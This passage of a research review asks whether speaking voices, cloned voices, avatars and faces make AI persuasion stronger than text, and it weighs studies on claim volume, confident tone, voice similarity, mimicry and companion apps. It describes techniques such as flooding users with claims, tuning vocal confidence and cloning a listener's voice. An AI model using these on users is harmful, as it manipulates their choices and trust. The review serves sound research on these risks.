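Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. When the researchers also made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as a debater, with about 55 words per message and a wait of 92 seconds before each one, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

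They attribute the AI's usual advantage to how much it says. It normally wrote 294 words per message, sent each message in under a second, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. At human speed it made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Accuracy mattered less, since the number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the total did. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong.

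Speech also limits how many words an AI can deliver, since a voice can't say 294 words in under a second. English speakers in conversation speak about 150 words a minute. The table uses that rate for speech and the published message lengths and times for text.

| Who is talking | Calculation | Words per minute | Words in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debater, typing without a break | 54 words in 95 seconds | 34 | 340 |
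| AI writing at human speed, without a break | 55 words in 92 seconds | 36 | 360 |
| Speaking AI that talks half the time | 150 ÷ 2 | 75 | 750 |
| Speaking AI that never stops | 150 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Writing AI, slower estimate | 6 messages of 294 words in 14 minutes | 126 | 1,260 |
| Writing AI, faster estimate | 7 messages of 294 words in 9 minutes | 229 | 2,290 |

The AI writes almost instantly, so the pace of a typed conversation depends on how fast the person reads and replies. The slower estimate uses the pace of the typical conversation in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. It is probably too low, because that average includes conversations with humans, who type more slowly than the AI. The faster estimate uses the pace from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, where everyone chatted with an AI.

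In a balanced conversation, then, a speaking model produces between a third and 60% as many words as a writing model. As a rough check, conversations in the feminism study averaged 1,310 words in 10.37 minutes, apparently counting both speakers, so a model that did half the talking would have said about 630 words in ten minutes.

Taking the step from word counts to persuasion is an inference, since Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text. Their results do allow an estimate. The AI moved opinions by about 13.9 points when it made 37 claims and by about 9.7 points when it made 12. If the effect rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as their analysis assumes, then

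effect ≈ 9.7 + 3.7 × ln(claims ÷ 12).

Because the formula is logarithmic, each extra claim adds less than the one before. In a 14-minute conversation, a model that talks half the time speaks about 1,050 words. The fast AI made one claim about every 52 words and the slow one made one every 29, so the speaking model would make between 20 and 36 claims. The formula gives an effect of 11.6 to 13.8 points for that range. Speech would reduce the effect by at most about 2 points, and possibly by almost nothing, because a model with less room can cut filler and keep the facts.

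This estimate assumes that a claim is equally persuasive whether people hear it or read it. Chaiken and Eagly's results suggest that difficult claims would lose some of their force in speech and easy ones might gain some. The estimate also assumes that the number of claims causes the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary that number separately from speed and length, and they can't say whether each claim helps or whether a long list just makes a case look strong. If people are persuaded by the look of a long list, speech could lose more force, because listeners never see the list.

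Vocal cues might make up for lost information, but the typed experiments give little support for that. When the AI slowed down, people rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but it became less persuasive. They also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a large study in which high-quality, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. These results don't rule out an effect of tone, because people in the typed conversations couldn't hear a voice.

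Switching from typing to speech could also help humans compete with AI at persuasion. It reduces the number of words the AI can deliver per minute but more than doubles the human's. A debater who types 34 words a minute can say 75 a minute in a balanced conversation, the same as the AI. If the AI's lead comes from speed, much of it should disappear over the phone. The fundraisers, who work by talking, might do especially well there. An AI could still draw on more facts, though, and it can hold thousands of calls at once.

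On a phone, a speaking assistant can also show a page of figures while it talks, which would restore much of the lost information.

Comparing results across studies can't settle whether speech or text is more persuasive. The largest shift in the feminism experiment was 9.6 points on a 100-point scale, less than the 13.9 points in the typed conversations. But the typed conversations covered different topics and used several models, most of them newer, with instructions to persuade. Any of these differences could explain the larger shift.

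### What people say aloud and what they type

Voice may also change what people tell an AI about themselves. People consistently use more words when they speak than when they type. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) analyzed 252 interviews conducted by an AI and found that spoken answers contained 236% more words and 28% more themes than typed ones.

The speakers used about 3.4 times as many words to cover about 1.3 times as many themes, so they covered less than 40% as many themes per word. *Information content in text and voice response formats for open-ended survey questions* reports a similar result from an experiment that varied whether people in the US spoke or typed their answers. The spoken answers were longer but only slightly more informative.

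Jain and Wang found a similar pattern in their students' debates with an AI. Most of the students had used both voice and text during the term, so the analysis could compare each student's spoken debates with their typed ones. Speaking added about 263 words per debate, compared with an overall average of 375. It also raised a measure of the range of ideas by 1.4 points, but the gain fell to about 0.18 after adjusting for the extra words, so talking seems to widen the range of what people say mainly because they say more.

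A longer answer doesn't necessarily reveal more secrets. A person asked why they stopped going to the gym might type "too busy", but say aloud that work got busy, then their sister fell ill, and they didn't like being seen there anyway. The spoken answer contains two more details that an assistant could use to sell a membership or offer sympathy. But someone who has decided to hide a drinking problem can leave it out of a long answer as easily as a short one.

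People seem to prefer typing to speaking when the subject is sensitive. Valli's interviewees said they were about equally willing to open up in either format, yet 55% would rather have typed, for comfort and privacy. MSI's *How to Communicate With AI Agents*, a research summary, reports that people prefer to share information by voice with a human agent and by text with an AI, and that they regard text as the more authentic way for a machine to communicate. Both findings fit the prediction from social presence theory that a more human-like listener makes people more guarded. But they concern preferences and self-reports, and testing whether people disclose fewer embarrassing facts to a voice requires counting the facts they disclose.

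Speakers can also reveal things they didn't choose to disclose, such as an accent, a tremor or a child crying in the next room. OpenAI classes accent and nationality as sensitive traits that a model could plausibly infer from audio alone. A model that processes audio directly receives all of this information, even from people who would never have typed it, unlike a system that transcribes speech first and gives the model only the text.

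## Experiments that change only the voice

Developers of speaking assistants have to choose a voice. Experiments that compare voices avoid most of the problems of comparing speech with text, because two recordings of the same script last about equally long and neither lets the listener skim. They can show that one voice influences listeners more than another, but not that either influences them more than text does. Some record only what listeners say they think, while others give listeners money to risk or a choice to make.

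### Emphasis and cheerfulness

When people talk, they stress what is new to the listener and hurry over what the listener already knows. A shop assistant whose customer has asked for a light camera might say "This one's light, and it's waterproof", with the stress on the last word. *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a talking agent is more persuasive when it uses stress in the same way. In the Amsterdam study, 212 people interacted with an agent that recommended a camera by text, in a standard synthetic voice or in a voice whose prosody was adapted to what the user already knew.

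People who heard the matched voice thought better of the brand than people who read the text, apparently because the agent seemed more human and its advice more personal. They only rated the brand and did not have to buy the camera. The reported advantage is over text, and isolating the effect of emphasis would require comparing the matched voice with the standard one. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 71 people. Groups that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two of them only if the difference is at least about 0.47 standard deviations, so a modest gain from better emphasis could have gone unnoticed.

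Torre (2017), in *The impact of voice on trust attributions*, studied behaviour instead, using an investment game. In each of 20 rounds, a virtual partner spoke a sentence and the player decided how much money to give it. A "generous" partner returned more than the player had invested, and a "mean" one returned less. Four women recorded the partners' sentences, once normally and once sounding amused, with funny videos to help them. The 108 players, all students earning course credit, each played two games.

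Players invested an average of £4.58 with a smiling voice and £4.38 with a neutral one. The partner's behaviour mattered far more. Players invested £5.63 with generous partners and £3.31 with mean ones, a gap more than 11 times as large as the one between the voices. The smiling voice raised investment in mean partners from £3.20 to £3.41 but made no clear difference to investment in generous ones. Players also rated smiling partners as more honest and sincere (4.61 against 4.09 on a seven-point scale), whether or not the partner was cheating them.

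*If your device could smile* (2020), a later article by Torre and colleagues on the same kind of game, concludes that a smiling voice keeps its advantage even as evidence builds that the partner can't be trusted. This would be worrying in a sales assistant, but the 2017 experiment is weak support for it. Because of a technical fault, players heard one of the two women with a Birmingham accent only as a generous partner and the other only as a mean one. When Torre analysed just the two standard-accent speakers, whom the fault hadn't affected, smiling had no significant effect, though this analysis used half the data and could have missed a real one. But some of the follow-up tests on the full data counted all 4,320 rounds as separate observations, although only 108 people played them, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

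The amused recordings were also higher in pitch and slightly faster than the neutral ones, so "smiling" here means several changes at once. The speakers were human, but the University of Luxembourg's *How synthetic voices can influence your choices* (2024) covers computer-generated speech. It reports that the type of synthetic speech affected which options people chose, whatever the options were.

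### Sounding confident

The most careful work on vocal persuasion also used human speakers. In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) had people read a script aloud twice without changing the words, once as they normally would and once in a way that might persuade a listener. Each listener heard only one recording.

| What the speaker recommended | Listeners | Outcome | Normal reading | Persuasive reading | Effect size (d) |
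|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A television | 713 | Attitude, 1 to 7 | 5.01 | 5.17 | 0.15 |
| A television, sometimes admitting the aim | 1,104 | Attitude, 1 to 7 | 4.78 | 4.98 | 0.18 |
| A task, in the speaker's own words | 1,086 | Attitude, 1 to 7 | 4.51 | 4.86 | 0.28 |
| A task, in the speaker's own words | 1,313 | Chose the task | 76% | 81% | about 0.19 |

The first three results are ratings. The last is behaviour, and its effect size is converted from the published odds ratio of 1.40. Listeners chose whether to spend the rest of the study guessing emotions from faces, as the speaker recommended, or from body posture. Little was at stake, but about one listener in twenty made a different choice because of how someone read a few sentences. The effect on behaviour was about as large as the effects on ratings, which is some evidence that listeners weren't just being polite when they gave their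 ratings.

Warnings did not visibly weaken the effect. In the first experiment, half the listeners saw a notice that the manufacturer had paid for the review. They liked the television less, but the persuasive reading still helped. The same happened in the second experiment when the speaker said the aim was to convince the listener to buy. In the third, listeners noticed that the persuasive readers were trying to influence them but still moved in the intended direction. Speakers who tried to persuade through their choice of words were just as easy to detect and had no effect. However, detecting a change in a small effect takes many more people than detecting the effect itself, so these experiments could have missed a substantial reduction caused by a warning.

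Van Zant and Berger attribute the result to confidence. Listeners found the persuasive readers more confident but no less sincere, and the readers said they had tried to sound confident. When they tried to persuade, they spoke louder, varied their volume more and raised their pitch. They also spoke faster in the first three experiments, but a fourth set of speakers did not. Only volume and its variation were associated with more favourable attitudes, while pitch and speed made no detectable difference.

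Volume explains little of the effect, however. In the fourth set of recordings, the persuasive readings were only one decibel louder on average, which is roughly the smallest change people can hear. In the first three experiments, accounting for both volume measures reduced the standardised effect of the persuasive reading only from 0.10 to 0.09. Most of what made these readings persuasive is therefore still unknown. A company could use the effect without knowing its cause, because developers can already give some voice models written instructions about tone, much as the experimenters instructed their readers, and then keep whichever version sells more.

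It is uncertain whether a confident tone would work for a machine. Van Zant and Berger suggest that people don't hold such a tone against a speaker because they think of nonverbal behaviour as spontaneous and hard to fake. That belief is reasonable for a stranger reviewing a television but not for a synthetic voice, which can sound as sure of something made up as it does of a fact. Users who have caught an assistant in a few confident mistakes may learn to ignore its tone.

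Pitch seems to matter more in other settings, but whether a higher or lower voice works better varies. *Persistence of voice-pitch bias against policy differences* reports that voters see political candidates with lower voices as more competent and trustworthy. But in economic games, listeners sent more money to speakers with higher voices, both male and female, according to PsyPost's *Voice pitch influences who we trust with money*. Torre also found that a high pitch, along with slow speech, generally increased investment in a virtual partner. This may be because people want authority from a leader and goodwill from someone holding their money. If so, the most persuasive voice for an assistant would depend on the task.

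### Voices like the listener's own

People tend to like others who resemble them, and a computer can now imitate anyone's voice after hearing a few seconds of speech. *Vocal similarity, timbre and persuasion in consumer-spokesperson interactions*, by Kimberly Hyun and colleagues in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, is about how alike two people's voices are. The University of Cincinnati's *UC research* (2026) describes the study under a headline about AI voice cloning, but mentions no clones among the voices tested.

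Timbre is the quality that distinguishes two voices even when they have the same pitch and loudness. *A Threat or a Promise?*, a dissertation with a chapter on the same question, describes how to measure the similarity of two voices' timbre. Software summarises how the energy in each voice is spread across frequencies as a list of numbers, and the closer the two lists are, the more alike the voices sound.

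Hyun's team applied this approach to more than 7,000 pitches from *Shark Tank*, a television show in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. (The figure presumably counts each investor's decision separately, since the show has about four pitches an episode.) Investors were more likely to back people who sounded like them. The team also looked at more than 2,000 Kickstarter crowdfunding campaigns, and campaigns raised more money when the spokesperson's voice was close to the average for the target audience. In four experiments with advertisements, listeners trusted similar-sounding speakers more.

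The real pitches involved real money, but nobody assigned the voices. A male investor's voice will usually be closer to a male founder's than to a female founder's, and people who share an accent may also share a background or industry. The Kickstarter result has a different problem, because an average voice may just be pleasant or easy to follow. The advertising experiments can address some of these alternative explanations, but they measured trust and persuasion among people listening to adverts, not investors' decisions.

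*Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2022) provides better evidence on actual clones. The researchers collected voice samples from 1,118 people in the United States and Canada by having them phone a number and read out a consent statement. Each person then decided whether to trust a computer-controlled partner in a game. For most people, a random draw determined whether they first received a message from the partner, usually a promise to play fair. Some read the message, some heard it in a default male voice, and some heard it in a copy of their own voice.

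The legal scholar Eyal Zamir, writing in the online law review Jotwell, describes the stakes in a later version of the game. A player could keep $1.25 or send it to the partner. The partner could then take everything, or roll a die that gave the player $3.50 on any number except one. A roll was worth about $2.92 to the player on average, so a player who thought the chance of a roll was above 43% could expect to gain by sending the money.

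The 2022 paper gives the results as regression coefficients. Together with the overall rate of trust, 75.4%, they imply approximately these figures:

| Message from the partner | People | Share who trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 567 | 68% |
| Text | 109 | 83% |
| Default male voice | 215 | 79% |
| Clone of the player's own voice | 227 | 86% |

The experiment measured behaviour with money at stake. The clone beat the default voice by about seven percentage points, but it did not significantly beat text. The 95% confidence interval for the comparison with text runs from about 5 points in favour of text to 12 in favour of the clone. The experiment suggests that a badly chosen voice may lose a little trust and a familiar one may restore it. That is a much weaker claim than saying cloning gives a machine a new power over people.

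A clone also matches the player's sex, while the default voice was male for everyone, and nearly half the players were women. Part of the clone's advantage may come from matching the player's sex. Schanke and colleagues ran a second experiment with 666 people that added randomly selected voices, and found that people trusted the partner more when its voice was acoustically closer to their own. But pitch was one of the four features they compared, and it differs strongly between men and women.

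Telling players that their partner was an AI made no detectable difference. *Digital Lyrebirds*, the journal version of the research, likewise found no evidence that this disclosure weakened a clone's effect, but it did find that the effect grew with the clarity and quality of the audio. The clones in the 2022 paper came from telephone recordings and sounded rough, so today's could have a larger effect. Zamir points out that players were told only that their partner was a bot. Knowing that it was imitating them might have put them on their guard.

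Companies would not find it hard to try this. Hyun told Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* about the research, and the magazine notes that firms could reuse voice samples from search and voice-command apps in personalised advertising. (Fraudsters who clone a relative's voice exploit recognition, which is a different thing from resemblance.)

Matching a voice to someone's personality has had less consistent results than matching its sound. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) describes a 2000 work by Nass and Lee, who found that people were drawn to synthetic voices that seemed to share their personality. It also describes a 2023 study by Maxim and colleagues, in which a virtual human delivered a mental health intervention. Making the virtual human sound as extroverted as the participant did not make it more attractive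 or the intervention more effective. The ratings depended instead on how extroverted the participants themselves were.

### Male and female voices

Voters often associate a deep voice with strength and competence, and past research has generally found women less persuasive than men on politics. With human speakers, it is hard to tell whether the voice is the cause, because men and women may also argue differently. Even trained actors struggle to keep their speaking style constant in a live conversation. With an AI caller, researchers can keep the instructions the same and change only the voice.

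Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and colleagues used this method in a study published in *PNAS* and described in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026). In May and June 2025, they recruited about 4,300 US adults, who answered three questions about government spending on national defence and three about aid to the poor. The researchers sorted people by gender and party before assigning them at random, so that each group had a similar mix. Each person then had a live phone call with an AI with a male-sounding or female-sounding voice, which tried to change their views on defence for half of them and on aid to the poor for the other half.

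The voice made no meaningful difference to how much people's attitudes changed. This is much stronger evidence than most null results in this field. If all 4,300 people completed their calls, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.09 standard deviations between the two voices. It measured changes in stated attitudes, not votes or donations. The AI had the same instructions in both groups, but the conversations were live, so what it said may have differed. Any such differences evidently did not give either voice an overall advantage.

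The study did also find that women tended to be more open to changing their minds than men, and that people shifted more on defence than on aid to the poor. The experimenters couldn't assign gender, so the gender gap might reflect something else that differed between the men and women who took part. The gap between topics could come from the topics themselves or from the quality of the AI's arguments on each.

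*The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's own summary of the experiment, reports an exception to the null result. Female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes, but male voices were not. A woman's voice calling for more military spending would presumably be an example. This would fit role congruity theory, which holds that people give less authority to speakers who step outside the role expected of them. The exception is weaker evidence than the overall null result because it depends on comparing smaller groups. Even a simple test of whether the effect of the voice differed between the two topics could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations or more, twice the smallest detectable overall effect.

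*Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine ...* (Videira and DeAndrea, 2026) found the same asymmetry in ratings of competence, trustworthiness and goodwill. Participants judged assistants that appeared male or female, and showed no general preference for either. They rated assistants they perceived as very feminine most credible on stereotypically feminine tasks and least credible on stereotypically masculine ones, while the task made no difference to ratings of masculine assistants.

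The two studies support each other less than they seem to, because one changed a voice and measured attitudes to policy, while the other varied whether an assistant appeared male or female and measured opinions of the assistant. Videira and DeAndrea's main result also depends on how feminine each participant found the assistant, which the researchers could not assign. People who see a machine as very feminine may also tend to hold strong views about what women are good at.

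The findings on candidates' pitch need not conflict with the phone study either. A voter choosing a candidate is judging a person, and may take a deep voice as a sign of what that person is like. Someone discussing the defence budget with a caller can judge the arguments, and accept them without having a high opinion of the caller.

### Enjoyment and perceived risk

A pleasant voice might also make people less careful. The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) describes a survey by Andrew Chen and colleagues of 277 people who use voice assistants. People who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk in it and had less intention of giving it up. Human-likeness was linked to perceived risk mainly through enjoyment, not directly.

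Chen's team used structural equation modelling, which starts from a diagram of what is supposed to cause what and tests how well the answers fit it. To see how this works, suppose that human-likeness has a correlation of 0.6 with enjoyment, and enjoyment has one of −0.5 with perceived risk. If human-likeness affects risk only through enjoyment, the correlation between the two should be

0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.30.

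A survey result of −0.30 would be consistent with the chain, but −0.50 would mean that enjoyment can't be the whole connection. This kind of model can therefore rule out some explanations, and Chen's results count against the idea that a human-like voice lowers people's concern even if they don't enjoy it.

But the reverse chain also predicts −0.30, because it multiplies the same two numbers. People who rarely worry about security may enjoy their assistant more, and people who enjoy it may come to describe it as more human. Enjoyment could also come first and influence both of the other answers. All three explanations fit the correlations equally well, but making the voice more robotic would increase caution only under the first, in which a more human assistant is more enjoyable and enjoyment reduces worry.

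The answers also came from the same people in one survey, so some of the pattern could reflect how cheerful respondents generally were. Everyone surveyed used a voice assistant, so the sample left out people who had avoided the technology over security worries. The outcomes were perceptions and intentions, not behaviour.

Experiments that rely on questionnaires have part of the same problem. Van Zant and Berger randomly assigned the reading, so they know that it made speakers seem more confident. But they didn't randomly assign how confident each listener found the speaker, and a listener who already wanted the television may have thought its reviewer sounded surer. Voorveld and colleagues describe voice as affecting human-likeness, which then affects brand attitude, and the second step has the same weakness. The Kansas survey has no random assignment at either step. To find out whether a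 human-like voice makes people careless, researchers would have to assign voices at random and record what users then do, such as whether they let the assistant read their messages.

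## Experiments with faces and avatars

A face adds several cues to a voice, such as gaze, expression and apparent age. Comparing a voice alone with the same voice plus a face would directly test whether these cues increase influence. Researchers more often compare an avatar with a text chatbot, which changes the voice and the face together, or compare avatars with each other. Research on human speakers gives some reason to doubt that seeing the speaker matters much. When Schroeder and Epley added video to recordings of job candidates, evaluators' judgments changed little.

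### Avatars that run on language models

The clearest result in favour of avatars comes from a shopping task in *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), which randomly assigned 576 people in the US to six groups. Four groups each talked aloud for at least five minutes with a different animated character: a beluga whale, a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an ordinary, unnamed woman. A fifth typed to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Before and after, everyone picked one product from each of four equally priced pairs, such as two shampoos, and the researchers counted how often they picked the one with less packaging.

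| Group | Rise in low-packaging choices (out of 4) | Adjusted difference from no conversation | Credibility rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 1.00 | 0.49 | 5.32 |
| Greta Thunberg | 1.07 | 0.61 | 4.74 |
| Emma Watson | 0.89 | 0.48 | 5.00 |
| Ordinary woman | 0.94 | 0.40 | 4.69 |
| Text chatbot | 0.62 | 0.00 | 4.69 |
| No conversation | 0.57 | – | – |

The fairest comparison is between the avatar of an ordinary woman and the text chatbot, because both had a neutral persona, parallel instructions and the same facts about packaging. Participants who used the avatar chose an average of 0.40 more low-packaging products out of four, or about 10 more per hundred choices (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 17). The four avatars didn't differ significantly from each other, so a famous face had no clear advantage over an unknown one.

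Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn credit the avatar interface as a whole, not the face alone. The avatar groups listened and spoke while the chatbot group read and typed, so the voice could account for the entire advantage. The wording also differed. An automated classifier found prompts to reflect in 84% of the text chatbot's output and 72% of the ordinary woman avatar's.

The text chatbot's lack of effect is surprising, because typed conversations with other models have shifted opinions by ten points or more. Its instructions may explain this. It kept its turns short, could bring up one comparison of packaging, and otherwise gave figures only when asked. If typed AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of facts, as Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest, this chatbot lacked the main advantage of text. The avatars had the same restriction, but it may have reduced their influence less.

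The avatars also changed only some outcomes. The shopping task was hypothetical, and the low-packaging product cost no more than the other. The avatars made no detectable difference on questions that required more commitment. People who had talked to one were no more willing to share climate information than people who had talked to nobody, and they pledged about the same proportion of a study bonus to a climate cause. Their support for climate policy didn't change either. Two months later, after some participants had had a second session, only the whale group still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the control group. Half the participants had dropped out by then, and the whale group's lead over the other avatar groups was not significant.

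Two smaller studies come closer to isolating the effect of a face. In *Future You*, the chatbot that plays an older version of the user, the text and voice groups also saw a still, artificially aged portrait of themselves, so the avatar added only movement to what the voice group had. The avatar made the future self slightly more vivid than the voice did (a gain of 1.08 points over a control chatbot, against 0.88), but no outcome differed significantly between the formats. With 23 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, so it can't rule out a smaller effect from a moving face.

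*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared a voice alone with a virtual human. The voice alone scored higher on trust (7.5 against 7.05 out of 10), quality (7.5 against 7.0) and effectiveness (8.15 against 7.2). The gap in effectiveness, about 0.6 standard deviations, would matter if it were real, but these are simple averages without a significance test.

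### Avatars that copy the user's movements

People in conversation tend to copy each other's posture and gestures, and psychologists have long suspected that this builds rapport. Software can make an avatar copy people too. In Bailenson and Yee's *Digital Chameleons* (2005), students in virtual reality listened to an artificial agent make an argument. The agent's head repeated some students' own head movements four seconds later, and replayed a previous participant's movements for the rest. Students whose own movements were copied found the agent more persuasive and rated its character more favourably.

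This is a neat design because the two groups heard the same argument from the same face. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, the speech lasted 195 seconds, 69 students took part, and the researchers dropped eight who noticed the copying. Since only students in the copied group had any copying to notice, dropping those eight may have removed the most observant or suspicious listeners from that group alone, which would make the agent look more persuasive than it was.

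Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, avoided that problem by having each person meet both kinds of avatar. The people and avatars took turns describing photographs. In the first study, with 50 people, participants felt slightly more rapport with avatars that copied them but did not trust them more. The second study had 40 people, and Hale and Hamilton registered the analysis in advance. Copying had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust, or on behavior in a virtual maze, where participants could ask the avatars for directions and decide whether to follow the advice.

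The second study had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first. The first estimate could have been too high, as estimates from small studies often are, so a weaker effect is still possible. *Mechanical Chameleons* (2021) lists other results that conflict with the first study, including an experiment by Ghazali and colleagues in which a robot copied people's head movements during three persuasive tasks. The copying seemed to make people like the robot more but didn't make it more persuasive.

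Copying a person's movements can still make a machine seem human. In *Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008), people interacted through very simple movements and tried to tell another person from a computer. When the computer copied them, they identified the human less often than chance. If the later null results are right, copying can make an avatar seem more human without making it more influential.

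These agents recited scripts or took turns with a fixed set of photographs. In *Listening and Mirroring*, Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested copying in open conversation. Twenty people each had four short talks in virtual reality with a counsellor that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model. In two of the talks, the counsellor copied their smiles, frowns, head tilts and slouching. The researchers separately varied its wording, which either acknowledged people's feelings and mentioned details they had given or stayed neutral and professional.

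The warmer wording raised the counsellor's empathy score by 6.9 points on average, and copying participants raised it by 2.8. Only the effect of wording was statistically significant, but a study of 20 people is too small to rule out a modest effect of copying. Women whom the counsellor copied for longer gave it higher ratings, but only eight women took part, and people who smile more may give kinder ratings anyway.

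The participants' comments help explain why movement is risky for a designer. One liked the counsellor's "inviting" posture, but another called its first head movement "a bit eerie", and a third thought its mouth looked unnatural. The version that didn't copy anyone also put one participant off because it kept too still. Several complained that the counsellor started talking when they had only paused to think, a problem that a better face would not solve.

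### Faces that resemble the user

An avatar's designer can also decide whose face to use. In experiments published in 2008, Bailenson, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues tested whether voters prefer candidates who look like them. They digitally blended photographs of politicians with photographs of either the voter who would judge them or somebody else, and the voters didn't notice the blending.

Resemblance mattered most when voters knew little about the candidates. A national sample judged two candidates for governor of Florida, Charlie Crist and Jim Davis. Most participants did not know either man, and they clearly preferred the one whose photograph contained part of their own face. A week before the 2004 presidential election, another sample judged George W. Bush and John Kerry. Strong partisans were unaffected, but independents and weak partisans leaned towards the candidate who looked more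 like them. In a third experiment, with possible candidates for 2008, party and policy mattered more than resemblance, which mainly helped the less familiar candidates. A commentator in Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them* found the results interesting, but also took them as a sign of how little a candidate's appearance can affect a real election.

A new assistant is roughly like an unknown candidate, while one that a person has used for a year is more like Bush or Kerry, so resemblance might help an avatar make a good first impression and then matter less. Resemblance may also work only when it is subtle. *Future You* cites research in which avatars with people's own faces seemed more uncanny than avatars with strangers' faces or audio alone.

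Human likeness may matter less than designers assume. In 2006, Zanbaka, Goolkasian and Hodges had a real person, a virtual human or a non-human virtual character deliver the same persuasive passage. The virtual speakers changed attitudes as much as the real people did, and audiences rated them more favourably. The study could have missed a small difference, and because it had no group that only heard the passage, it can't show what seeing a speaker adds. But the result fits the later shopping trial, where the whale's effect on choices did not differ significantly from those of the human avatars.

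Zanbaka and Goolkasian also found that men were more persuaded by female speakers and women by male ones. Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024) found weak signs of this pattern with language-model agents that discussed health in virtual reality. People tended to look longer at an agent of the opposite gender. They also chose healthy snacks more often with such an agent, but that difference was not significant. The large study of AI phone calls found no overall difference between male and female voices, but this doesn't rule out the pattern, because opposite effects on men and women would cancel out in the average.

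### Rating a photograph and following advice

The best-known evidence that people can trust an artificial face comes from still images. In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid tested faces made with StyleGAN2, then a state-of-the-art image generator. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* reports that people who tried to tell the artificial faces from real ones were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training raised this to 59%. Another 223 people rated the faces' trustworthiness from 1 to 7, giving the artificial ones an average of 4.82 and the real ones 4.48. Nightingale and Farid suggested that the generator produces rather average faces, which people tend to trust.

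Later researchers have mostly studied how realistic artificial faces look. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025) cites several papers which found that people judge artificial faces to be more realistic than real ones, but only one for the finding on trust. It reports that Miller and colleagues think artificial faces mislead people because they seem more average and familiar, and less memorable. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025), Kramer, Jones and colleagues found that AI images of people the viewer already knows can also pass as real.

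A difference of a third of a point between photographs is weak evidence about whether anyone would take an avatar's advice. The raters saw one face after another and had no other information. If a bank gave its savings assistant the most trustworthy face from the set, customers would have no less trustworthy face to compare it with. They would also know that the assistant was a machine and hear what it recommended. If it recommended an account that pays less than the one they already have, that would be a much better reason to distrust it than its face. In Torre's investment game, a partner's behaviour mattered far more than its smiling voice, and a face may likewise matter less once people can judge an avatar by what it does.

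Ratings are also an unreliable measure of avatars' influence. In the shopping trial, people gave the ordinary woman and the text chatbot the same credibility score, 4.69, although the woman changed their choices and the chatbot didn't. The Thunberg avatar had the largest effect on choices but scored only 4.74, well below the whale. A company that screened its avatars by asking people which one they trusted could easily miss the one that changed behaviour most.

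*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes an experiment with a Korean-language AI counsellor, shown either as a photograph of a person or as a machine-like figure. The researchers also varied how much the counsellor revealed about its supposed inner life. Their results suggest that people may judge the same revelations differently depending on which picture they see.

People may also disclose less to a chatbot with a face. *From robots to chatbots*, a research review, describes a counselling experiment in which users disclosed less to a chatbot that had a visual cue, especially when it had an introverted personality. Social presence theory predicts this reduced disclosure. A company that wants personal data, or a therapist who wants candour, might therefore do better with a chatbot that has no face.

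### Avatar companions

Companion apps apply these ideas commercially. *Future You* notes that Replika and Character.AI have attracted millions of users. Replika gives each user an animated character to name, dress and talk to by text or voice. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its Grok app a character called Ani, an anime-style young woman who speaks, gestures and dances. At launch, talking to her also raised an affection score, which unlocked new content.

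Experiments with research avatars are a poor guide to the effects of products such as Replika and Ani. Conversations in the experiments lasted minutes, and participants talked to whichever character the researchers assigned, whereas Replika's users design their own and can keep it for years. Comparing Ani's users with people who only talk to Grok's ordinary voice wouldn't isolate the effect of the face either. The two groups chose different products, and Ani's affection score might keep people coming back even if they never looked at the screen.

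A controlled test would give people the same companion and randomly decide who can see it. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) says that researchers still need to test what a visible body adds to a voice, and it offers software for doing so. The software captures the sound of a commercial voice assistant and uses it to animate an avatar. It worked with two services without changes to its code. One group could see the avatar while another only heard the same assistant, although the conversations would still diverge as people answered differently. Because the avatar responds only to simple features of the sound, it would be better for testing the effect of a moving face than the effect of well-timed smiles.

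## Experiments with physical robots

A robot in the room can do things that a voice or an avatar can't, such as come closer, hand something over or block a doorway. To test whether physical presence adds influence, researchers can have one group meet a robot in person and another group see it over live video, with the robot saying and doing the same things for both.

### In the room or on a screen

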